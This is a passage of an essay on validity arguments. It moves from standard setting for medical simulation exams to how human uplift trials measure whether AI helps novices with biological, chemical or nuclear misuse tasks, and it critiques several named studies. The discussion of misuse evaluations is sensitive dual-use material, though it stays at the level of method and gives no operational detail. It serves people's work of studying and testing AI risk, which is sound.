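Nine judges made the Angoff and patient safety estimates, while a separate group of ten examiners gave the global grades, which may explain part of the gap. The examiners thought that 73 of the 85 students they watched, or 86%, deserved to pass. If the earlier class was about as good, then by the examiners' standard the Angoff cut score was too lenient and the borderline-group cut score was too harsh.

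Tappan and colleagues prefer the patient safety method, which sets a separate pass mark for items that every judge considers essential to safety. They argue that it fits what examiners care about, since safety scores predicted the examiners' verdicts better than total scores did. That finding is uncertain because only 12 students failed. They also cite the method's high pass rate as an advantage, because failing many students would burden staff and students. That concern is legitimate, but choosing a method for its pass rate makes the standard depend on the pass rate.

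The method also protects patients less than Tappan and colleagues suggest when they say it ensures that unsafe students don't pass. The exam had 14 essential items, so a student could omit two and still reach 85%, yet one judge had commented that more than one safety error would put a student below minimum competence.

Dwyer, Wright and colleagues (2016), in *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, studied a six-station OSCE in sports medicine for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. One of 21 junior residents failed under a yes-or-no Angoff method, while six failed under each of the two borderline methods. All the senior residents passed under every method.

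The cut scores probably differ mainly because the methods were based on different people. The Angoff judges imagined a borderline junior and produced a cut score of 39% after an allowance for measurement error. The borderline methods pooled juniors with seniors and fellows and produced a cut score of 56%. Dwyer and colleagues consider a failure rate of nearly 30% unacceptable and say the lower mark identifies juniors who are behind their peers. But they also say the exam is meant to establish a minimum level of competence, and keeping up with one's peers doesn't guarantee that.

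Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, set a pass mark for a simulated procedure in which doctors insert a thin tube into a newborn's airway to deliver a drug to the lungs. They report cut scores of 70.6% from the Angoff method, 66% from contrasting groups and 63.4% from the borderline group. The last figure appears to be a mistake, because it matches the average of all 40 performances (31.70 out of 50). Their results give 29.42 for the borderline performances, or 58.8%.

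The study recommends the highest of its candidate pass marks, 35 out of 50, because that is likely to be safest for patients. A higher pass mark probably keeps out more unsafe doctors, but that reasoning would equally support 40 or 45. At least one performance that both judges rated as a pass scored only 32, so it would fail at 35.

Different methods of setting a pass mark can disagree even when the calculations are sound. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* quotes the measurement theorist Robert Brennan, who saw little reason to expect different methods to agree. Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* treats every method as a matter of judgement. An exam board therefore has to decide what a pass should mean before it chooses a method, and then check whether people who pass can do the job.

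### The cost of a wrong decision

Any cut score on an imperfect test will misclassify some people. Suppose 1,000 trainees take a test, and it fails 80% of the 100 who are not competent and 10% of the other 900.

| | Not competent | Competent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Pass | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Suppose 1,000 trainees take a test that fails 80% of those who are not competent and 10% of those who are. If 100 of the trainees are not competent, the test correctly fails 80 of them but also fails 90 of the 900 competent trainees, so only 47% of the 170 who fail are not competent. Wrong fails outnumber correct ones because there are so many more competent trainees. Better teaching would make a fail even weaker evidence of incompetence. If only 20 of the 1,000 were not competent, the same error rates would fail 114 trainees, only 14% of them correctly.

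A retest helps some of the competent trainees who failed. If the 170 trainees who failed take the test again with the same error rates and no further training, 81 of the 90 who are competent will pass. However, 16 of the 80 who are not competent will also pass, which raises the number of wrong passes from 20 to 36.

Raising the cut score reduces wrong passes but increases wrong fails, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the cut score in the example was 60. The last three columns of the table give each wrong fail a weight of 1.

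| Cut score | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Total cost if a wrong pass costs 1 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 37 | 34 | **71** | 219 | 774 |
| 60 | 20 | 90 | 110 | **190** | 490 |
| 65 | 9 | 195 | 204 | 240 | **375** |

The best of these cut scores is 55 if a wrong pass and a wrong fail are equally bad, and 65 if a wrong pass is 20 times worse. A hospital can therefore set a lower cut score for supervised residents than an examining body should set for doctors who will work alone. Wrong fails can also harm patients if they leave a hospital with too few doctors who can do the procedure.

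Someone has to estimate how harmful a wrong pass and a wrong fail would be, and the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges wants exam boards to have an explicit policy on this. Otherwise, choosing a standard-setting method sets the balance between the two errors without anyone noticing. In this example, the contrasting-groups method would put the cut score at about 62, which is the best choice only if a wrong pass is nine times as bad as a wrong fail. Jørgensen and colleagues note that examiners can move the cut score away from the crossing point if one error worries them more.

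Exam boards must also decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. According to the Academy, examiners tend to want extra conditions, such as passing a minimum number of stations, while measurement specialists prefer a single total because results from one station are unreliable. The specialists have a point, since a good candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 stations would have only a 54% chance of passing them all. But a total can hide a dangerous mistake, so it seems reasonable to make a few safety items compulsory, especially where a retest is cheap.

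### What testing does to people

Consequences evidence covers the effects of both the testing and the decisions that follow, whether good or bad, intended or unintended. Testing residents on lumbar puncture might protect patients and prompt residents to practise, but it might also send competent residents for training they don't need. Doctors weigh the benefits and harms of screening tests, such as the PSA test, in the same way.

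A correlation between residents' scores and their patients' complications doesn't show that testing changed anything, so it isn't evidence of the consequences of testing. A hospital could measure the effect of testing by giving all its residents the same training, randomly assigning half to take the test and act on the results, and comparing the two groups' complications. Detecting a fall in the complication rate from 10% to 7% would take about 1,350 punctures in each group, and more if each resident performed several.

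Researchers rarely collect evidence about the consequences of testing, whether or not they regard consequences as part of validity. In Cook, Hatala and colleagues' review of 417 simulation studies, only 20 (5%) reported any. In 14 of those, the evidence was that the researchers had set a cut score, which affects a test's consequences but isn't itself a consequence. No study reported an unanticipated effect. Reviews outside simulation found such evidence in two of 22 assessments of clinical teaching and in 11 of 55 studies of tools for observing trainees at work.

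Some of this evidence is discouraging. Kroboth, Hanusa and Parker (1996) studied an exercise in which a senior doctor watched interns examine a patient and then gave them feedback. Right afterwards, the interns recalled only 46% of the teaching points the senior doctors had recorded. When a test has no benefit, the cause may be the scoring, the cut score, the choice of construct or the response to the results. For example, a hospital could correctly identify every resident who needs help but fail to help them because its remedial course is poor.

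In *Using Kane’s validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* (2025), 14 cardiology trainees scanned a simulated heart with ultrasound, and four raters scored them and wrote comments. The assessment was meant to help them learn, not to pass or fail them, so the implications inference depended mainly on whether they used the feedback. In interviews two weeks later, almost all said the feedback had prompted them to learn more, and one had gone back to textbooks to study the anatomy. Others remembered little of what the raters had written. A junior trainee found the comments too technical, while some senior trainees expected little benefit.

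The researchers acknowledge that they have better evidence of learning than of changed practice. The evidence of learning comes only from trainees' self-reports, with no comparison group, and one of the raters also interviewed them, which may have encouraged politeness. This is probably enough to justify continuing with low-stakes feedback, but it would not justify using the scores to decide who may scan patients.

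### Practising until everyone passes

Under a mastery standard, trainees practise for as long as they need to reach a fixed level of performance. *Mastery learning improves students skills in inserting intravenous access* traces the idea to the educationist Benjamin Bloom in 1968. The Scottish boot camp for lumbar puncture uses this kind of standard, and so does a programme at Northwestern University in Chicago for inserting central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein. *Tapping into Efficient Learning* explains that the Chicago residents had to keep practising on a simulator until they reached a minimum score.

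A wrong fail in mastery learning leads to more practice instead of a lost career, which is a good reason to set a higher passing mark. Judges often set this mark with a version of the Angoff method in which they imagine a well-prepared trainee instead of a borderline one. *Creation and Implementation of a Mastery Learning Curriculum for Emergency Department Thoracotomy* defined the well-prepared trainee as a resident who could open a patient's chest in an emergency safely, successfully and without supervision.

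Asking judges about a well-prepared candidate instead of a minimally competent one can raise the standard considerably. In *Education Research*, 12 senior doctors estimated that a minimally competent junior neurology resident would complete 66% of the critical actions in one simulated stroke case and 61% in another. For a well-prepared resident, they estimated 85% and 82%. After a short course, the residents reached the lower standard but not the higher one.

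There is some evidence that mastery programmes help patients. *The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care* summarises a study in which central-line infections fell significantly after 51 trainees had completed such a programme. The researchers compared infections with those from an earlier period, so other improvements in the hospital could have contributed. In another study in the review, complications fell after a similar course, but doctors had also begun to use ultrasound more often, which makes the procedure safer. Neither result shows that the pass mark was right, because trainees might have done as well with a lower mark, or better with a higher one.

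*Setting proficiency standards for simulation-based mastery learning* reports a contrasting-groups cut score of 91% for a hip-fracture simulator. The researchers had previously warned that cut scores from this method are too low for deciding when novices can move on to supervised operations. The method sets a score that separates novices from experts, and a novice can reach that score while still performing well below the level they could achieve with practice.

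Repeated testing also gives trainees more chances to pass by luck. Someone with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five, without improving. Trainees' scores may also rise because they get used to the simulator. When Xie and colleagues' participants repeated the virtual lumbar puncture, novices gained an average of 2.1 points, but experienced physicians gained 2.5. The physicians had probably learned more about the controls than about lumbar puncture. Requiring two passes in a row on different cases would reduce both problems.

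*Making the case for mastery learning assessments* calls for research on how these tests affect learners, educational systems and patients before anyone treats a pass mark as justified. A hospital could start by comparing residents who barely passed with those who passed comfortably. If the first group's patients have more complications, the mark is probably too low.

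## What simulated misuse tasks measure in AI uplift studies

A hospital tests residents to decide which of them may treat patients. Researchers running a human uplift study only compare a group that has AI with a group that doesn't, so they don't have to decide anything about individual participants. Readers can take a difference between the groups as evidence that AI raised scores on these tasks, that AI helps novices do the kind of work the tasks represent, or that AI raises the risk of real misuse. Each claim needs its own interpretation-use argument and also depends on the assumptions in the rows above it in the table.

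| Claim | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| AI raised scores on these tasks | The groups were alike at the start. The control group didn't use AI. Scorers treated both groups the same. The tasks were neither so easy nor so hard that help from AI couldn't show. |
| AI helps novices do the relevant work | The scores reward what makes the work succeed. The tasks include its difficult parts. The result would hold for similar tasks, other novices and other AI systems. |
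| AI raises the risk of real misuse | Real attackers resemble the participants and can get the same help. The steps that the study left out wouldn't stop them anyway. |

Comparing groups avoids some of the problems that exams have. If an instrument lowers everyone's score by the same amount, the difference between the group averages doesn't change. Errors in individual scores also average out over large groups. Researchers therefore don't have to show that the participant with the highest score is the most skilled.

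Uplift studies have to show that AI raised the scores by improving something that matters. Suppose experts mark written plans out of 100, and in practice half the marks depend on how well a plan reads and half on whether it would work. If AI adds 20 marks for readability and leaves the other marks unchanged, the average score rises by 20. Random assignment would establish that AI caused the rise, but the plans would be no more likely to work.

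### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. Half had a background in biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

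For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions five days a week. They worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together, the tasks model viral reverse genetics (making a virus from its known genetic sequence), though the trial used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no method, and allowed unlimited attempts.

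An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training on LLMs before the assignment. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, and only four of its members later reported using any.

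The scoring was unusually objective. Success depended mostly on instrument readings, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples. The researchers mixed the two groups' samples together, so the people measuring them didn't know who had used AI.

Some of the thresholds changed during or after the study. On the second day, the researchers added an easier standard for moving on from micropipetting because so few people had met the original one. After the study ended, they cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, explaining that the limited material they had supplied made the original unrealistic. Changing a pass mark after the test is normally a warning sign, but the researchers didn't yet know which results belonged to which group, so they couldn't have picked a threshold to favour one of them. The change still altered what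 counted as success, and the ratio between the groups might have been different at the original level.

The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it.

Nine completions are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Given the 6.6% success rate in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

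The trial is evidence against the most confident predictions. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected completion rates of 27.0% with AI and 12.0% without, a difference of 15 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the trial runs from 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group, so a rise of 15 points is very unlikely. But the predicted rates also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial doesn't rule that out.

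| Estimate | Success rate with AI divided by rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, from a model that pools all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A new task of the same kind, from the same model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last two rows come from a Bayesian model in which AI's effects on the five tasks are treated as related, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others. The model also allows for differences in skill between participants. It extracts more information than a count of the nine completions, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on a new task. However, the researchers ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the prediction depends on the assumption that a new task would resemble the five they tested. The pooled estimate of about 1.4 therefore suggests that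 AI probably helped a little, though the data are also compatible with no effect. An effect much above 2.6 is unlikely for tasks like these.

Cell culture gave the clearest hint of a benefit. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (*P* = 0.059), and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (*P* = 0.025). This second result is weaker than it looks because excluding people who dropped out weakens random assignment's protection against bias, the researchers tested only for a benefit and not for harm, and cell culture was one of four tasks they tested separately.

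### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 participants worked entirely on a computer, on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or problems.

That interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The effect is still large, but novices with AI were wrong more than 80% of the time.

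The researchers randomly assigned 47 people who had a scientific or technical background and could program to do a coding task, usually just one, with or without AI. Ten others, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions for the other six benchmarks. The researchers gave these ten AI on every other question. This keeps differences in ability between participants from distorting the comparison, but a participant who learned some virology from AI on one question could use it on the next without AI, which would make the benefit of AI look smaller.

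On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Expert virologists scored 22.2% without AI, but their score isn't evenly comparable with the novices' because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

AI often did better alone than novices did with AI. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI averaged 25.3%. A novice who copies a correct answer from a chatbot gets the mark without having learned anything. This doesn't undermine a claim about what a novice and an AI can do together, since someone with bad intentions could use AI too, but it is a serious problem if readers assume that the novice now understands the biology and would notice when the AI was wrong.

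The benefit also depended on what the control group had. On the Long-Form Virology benchmark, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without AI scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper removed the need to search the literature, which may be where AI helps most.

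### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier laboratory study of ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, five using ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five using only the internet. They had two attempts, each lasting about three days.

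Four of the five people with AI finished, as did three of the five without it. Because seven successes can't split evenly between two groups, the AI group would come out ahead half the time by luck alone. A final laboratory analysis confirmed the product for only three people with AI and two without. Staff also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so neither group's success rate measures how often novices succeed unaided.

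The pilot was more useful as response-process evidence. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. People using o1 said its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should concentrate on describing such problems instead of testing for statistical significance. These descriptions help researchers understand how AI helps or gets in the way, but a government or company that wants to know how much AI helps still needs a large enough control group.

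### Why the results don't contradict each other

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 57 | 10 |
| Tasks | Five in a laboratory | 206 questions and four coding tasks | One in a laboratory |
| Time allowed | 156 hours in total | Up to 13 hours on one task | Two attempts of about three days |
| AI | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 | ChatGPT o1 |
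| Success or accuracy with AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% | 4 of 5 people |
| Success or accuracy without AI | 6.6% | About 5% | 3 of 5 people |

The two studies from 2026 used many of the same AI models, so better AI can't explain why Zhang's team found a bigger effect. The main difference is that participants in Zhang's study only had to produce a correct answer, while those in the laboratory study had to ask for it, recognize that it was right and then carry it out.

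The laboratory trial also required people to succeed at three tasks in a row, which can hide a large benefit on most of the work if AI doesn't help with the hardest part. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% on each of two tasks but leaves it at 10% on the third, and success on one task doesn't affect the others. The share of people who complete all three would rise from 2.5% to 6.4%. With 76 people in each group, that means about five completions instead of two, a difference the trial could easily have missed.

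Molecular cloning seems to have been one such part. Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong recommendations for it, and that AI users asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes trial co-author Joe Torres as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

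The evidence is mixed on whether tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing something by hand, explains the whole gap. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But more than half the internet group completed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed transcripts from the trial and concluded that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing hand skills were not the only barrier.

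Models that do well on expert-level questions can still give novices bad advice. One likely reason is that specialists write the benchmark questions and include the relevant details in the right technical language, while a novice at the bench may not know which details matter. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Using AI more didn't predict success in cell culture, which suggests that encouraging people to ask more questions wouldn't have been enough.

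Working scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### Written plans and newer models

Most earlier research on misuse used only paper exercises. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 classroom exercise in which non-scientists questioned chatbots, with no control group, and a 2024 study in which the research organization RAND compared 15 teams and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were.

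Gupta's team, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger version with an unreleased model. The 527 participants had at most limited training in the relevant science, and each wrote a plan for a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. One group planned without AI, another with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Experts rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing whether AI had been used.

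The researchers counted uplift as material only if AI improved the same rating both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the rating scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard, and it no longer did in a repeat test after Amazon changed the model.

A domain that fell short may still have seen some uplift, because the rule was strict and each group had only about 45 people per domain. The evidence from revised plans is also weak, because a second day of work would probably improve a plan even without AI, and no group revised its plans without AI for comparison. Above all, the ratings are experts' predictions, since nobody carried out the plans. They measure how convincing a plan looks to an expert, which doesn't establish that a novice could follow it, the stage where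 Hong's participants had trouble.

Companies also report uplift trials in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials on planning to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its use of stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They add that some previous uplift studies included only eight to ten people.

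AI has improved since Hong's trial. A chart by Rodriguez and colleagues shows that 2026 models give more accurate laboratory advice than models from mid-2025. If wrong advice was a large part of what held the AI group back, people using current models might do better. But the chart measures only the accuracy of advice, and it would take another trial to show whether more novices would finish. Tests of AI working alone can't show this either. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. It can't measure uplift because it has no human participants to compare.

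### Milestones and final success

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by scoring how far each person got. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group completed each step, except for the completion of molecular cloning. Using a model, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% for each task that AI helped people get further.

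The score of 21 to 1 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Only someone who has completed the first step of a task can complete the second, so an early lead tends to carry through later steps. The analysis was also exploratory.

Scoring early steps can also reward the wrong thing. Someone who confidently starts with unsuitable materials advances on a step count but may be no closer to finishing. The AI group's quick but often mistaken requests for materials show that this could happen. Researchers could test how useful a milestone is by checking whether the people without AI who reached it usually went on to succeed. If they did, and more people reach the milestone with AI, AI has probably brought them closer to success. If most of those without AI failed at the next step, AI may only have moved the point of failure.

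The right measure also depends on the claim. Final success better measures what novices can complete in eight weeks. Partial progress may be more relevant to people who would keep trying for a year, if they would eventually get past the step where participants failed.

Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty, but they disagree about what is suitable. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can do without AI, because a task that most of the control group completes leaves little room for improvement. The risk, as Hong's trial shows, is that almost nobody can do the task with AI either, in which case the study reveals very little. Hong and colleagues found that expert opinion and small-scale testing had given badly wrong estimates of how hard their tasks were, so a larger pilot would help.

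### How many tasks are enough?

Case specificity has a parallel in uplift studies, because AI may help with one task and not with the next. If researchers estimate the average benefit across many possible tasks, their uncertainty has two main parts:

error variance = (variance in AI's benefit between tasks ÷ number of tasks) + error from sampling people

Testing more people reduces the error from sampling participants, but not the error from sampling tasks. Suppose the true benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one task, this variation alone gives a standard error of 10 points, even if a million people take part. With five tasks it gives about 4.5 points, and with fifty about 1.4.

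Zhang's team sampled biology questions widely, but only ten people answered the 206 written and multiple-choice questions, at most two per question. Those results generalize better to other questions than to other novices. Hong's study has the opposite weakness, because it tested many more people on only five tasks. The Los Alamos pilot tested few people on a single task.

The formula assumes that researchers pick tasks roughly at random from those they care about, as an exam board might pick cases. Hong and colleagues chose theirs because they form a sequence. Their sequence is good content evidence for that workflow, since the core tasks are steps a person would need to complete. It is weaker support for the estimate of 1.42 on a new task, which is calculated as if the five tasks were a sample of a wider field.

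Even for that one workflow, the trial left out parts of the real process. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the cloning task was simpler than cloning often is in practice. AI might help more with some of these missing parts, such as planning, and less with others, but the published result doesn't show which.

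### What researchers should report

Readers can judge these assumptions only if researchers publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for AI developers who report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the checklist, developers should report the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the number of test items, how closely human graders agreed and how uncertain the results are. They should also state which results would show whether a dangerous capability was present, which would make it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards.

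McCaslin and colleagues wrote the checklist for benchmarks, though an appendix gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. They say it covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A company could complete every item and still have chosen tasks that leave out the hard part of the work.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials in which people use AI. It separates the question of whether AI caused a difference from whether the scores measure the right thing, and warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing. It also recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which neither of Hong's cell culture results would meet. A threshold that strict would reduce false positives, but studies with small samples would miss more real effects. Missing an effect may be the worse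 mistake when that effect is help with a biological weapon, so reporting the full range of plausible effects is more useful than reporting only whether the result is significant.

Hong's team registered its main outcome in advance, published its analysis code and disclosed its changes to the thresholds. Gupta's team describes the system it tested as a pre-release frontier model, so readers can't easily relate the results to any product they know.

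Developers can't always publish a full description of a misuse task, because the details could help someone misuse biology. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body in their report. Public readers would then have to accept some of the content evidence without seeing it, including evidence that the tasks cover the steps where a novice would be most likely to fail.

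## Evidence that could link simulated misuse to real misuse

Surgeons who pass a simulator exam go on to operate, and pilots go on to fly, so researchers can compare test scores with real work, though they often don't. Researchers studying misuse can't make this comparison. They can't stage an attack, real attackers hide, and people who give up early usually leave no record. Successful attacks are also very rare. A database used by Gupta and colleagues lists 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 23, and none caused 100 or more casualties. With no recorded cases, no study can show that test scores predict attacks on that scale.

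The closest parallel in aviation is an engine failure on take-off, where regulators also have to rely on the match between the simulated event and the real one. But engineers can shut down an engine on a test flight and measure how the aircraft responds, and investigators can study the recordings when an engine fails in service. The pilots in the simulator are also the people who would have to handle a real failure. Researchers running an uplift study have no measured attack to copy, and their participants are standing in for the real attackers.

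Reynolds describes four common ways to support extending a result to new cases: testing some of those cases directly, varying the features that might matter, drawing on background knowledge, and repeating the study in different settings. Researchers studying misuse can't test real misuse directly, but they can use the other three. They need to support the claim that if AI helps people with a proxy task, it would help about as much with the real one.

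### What practitioners worry about

Paskov and colleagues asked 53 people for interviews about uplift studies, and 16 agreed. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. They did not expect to publish three of these studies, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies see the problem.

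Several practitioners doubted that their tasks were realistic. A real attacker can choose among many routes and switch when one fails, but researchers have to limit the routes to keep a study manageable. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Paskov and colleagues think such limits are often unavoidable, and defensible if researchers state them clearly and choose them to fit the research question.

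Researchers also can't recruit attackers, the people they most want to study, and the students and professionals who stand in for them have different motives and constraints. One practitioner used law students because practising lawyers cost too much, but that substitution is easier to check because researchers could later test a few lawyers. Many critics of novice trials would rather study people with some relevant training who are stuck on a particular step. They argue that such people can use AI's help sooner than novices can, and that some past attackers were trained scientists. However, novices are far more numerous, so both groups seem worth testing.

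Participants may also be worse at using AI than attackers will be in a few years. One practitioner complained that people confuse how well participants use a model now with how well they would use it after long practice. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know both. Researchers could get some idea of the difference by giving part of the AI group several more weeks of training before the trial starts. If the extra training raised uplift sharply, the result from briefly trained participants would be a poor guide to what people will eventually be able to do with the model.

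### Do the tasks include the hard parts?

Expert review requires fewer resources than any other check. Specialists could list the steps that a real attempt requires and mark those most likely to stop a novice, before they see which steps the study tests. If they agreed that the study had left out a step that usually stops people, that would be evidence against applying its result to real misuse. One of the practitioners also suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a study begins, how well they think the task substitutes for a real attempt.

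Specialists can be wrong about which steps are hard. They greatly overestimated how many participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would finish, with or without AI. Their lists of hard steps therefore need checking against where people fail on lawful versions of the same steps.

Researchers can also have experienced scientists or security professionals attempt the proxy task without AI. If they did no better than novices, the task would probably not measure the relevant skill, but doing better would be only weak evidence that it does, for the same reasons as in simulator research.

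Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. AI may have made the novices better than experts at the underlying work, or the questions may have tested knowledge that AI supplies easily but that isn't enough for laboratory work. Hong's results make the second explanation more plausible, though the two studies used different tasks and participants, and Zhang's experts had less time per question.

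### Does the benefit carry over to lawful work?

Some participants in uplift studies will later take laboratory or security jobs. Researchers could follow them and compare their proxy-task scores with how often their experiments work, or how many real weaknesses they find in networks they have permission to attack. A correlation near zero among people with similar experience would be strong evidence against the task's validity.

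A high correlation between simulated and real performance would not show that AI's effect on one carries over to the other. Suppose that scores on a written task depend on planning, and that people who plan well also tend to have good laboratory technique. Scores would then correlate with success in the laboratory. But if AI improved only the plans, and most experiments failed because of poor technique, AI would raise the scores much more than the success rate.

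Researchers need to measure how AI affects lawful work as well as performance on proxy tasks. One practitioner pointed out that companies often introduce new technology in stages. If a biotechnology company gave an AI system to half its laboratories first, for reasons unrelated to their ability, researchers could compare the two halves. The claim that proxy scores predict real misuse would look weak if AI greatly improved those scores but made no difference to the company's experiments of the same kind. Even if the two results agreed, researchers couldn't assume that AI would help a novice carry out an attack to the same degree, because employees have training and don't need to work in secret.

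Researchers can compare computer-based and physical tasks in a similar way. Zhang's and Hong's studies differed in too many ways to show why AI helped so much more in Zhang's. A better study would have the same people write a protocol for a harmless procedure and then try to carry it out.

A comment on a post by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio suggests having a trusted scientist test protocols that people wrote with AI. Comparing the scientist's results with the writers' own attempts would help to explain failures. If a trained scientist could make the protocols work and the writers couldn't, the writers probably lacked technique. If the scientist failed too, the protocols were probably wrong.

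### A proposal to measure similarity

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose choosing proxy tasks by measuring how similar they are to the harmful task. In their example, experts rate each task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the biology it requires and how easily others could detect it. A formula converts the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers then measure AI uplift on both tasks in many proxy-target pairs and estimate how similar a proxy must be to predict uplift on its target.

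The procedure is attractive because researchers would have to say what makes two tasks alike, so that others could check their claim. But it requires measuring uplift on the target task, which nobody can do when the target is a real attack. Researchers could instead use pairs of lawful tasks and assume that the pattern holds for harmful ones. That would be useful evidence, and the main text of the proposal recommends starting with tasks that are similar but distinct. However, it would not cover features that lawful tasks lack, such as the need to avoid arrest.

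Vaccaro and colleagues also give two different standards for an acceptable proxy. In the main text, they suggest that the proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. In the appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation.

In the appendix's biological example, the proxy is designing a protocol to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire materials that could be misused. From a similarity score of 0.78, the model predicts an 88% chance that the proxy is good enough. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the model's parameters for illustration. With those parameters, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being good enough, so the 88% is weak evidence for the value of similarity.

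In the ratings behind the example, the two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 on 14 of the 18 features, which cover thinking, knowledge and resources. They differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four features that describe risk, such as detectability and potential scale. A single similarity score can therefore be high even though the tasks differ most on the features that make one of them dangerous. The proposal is a reasonable research plan, but it has not yet produced a validated proxy task.

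### Logs, incentives and forecasts

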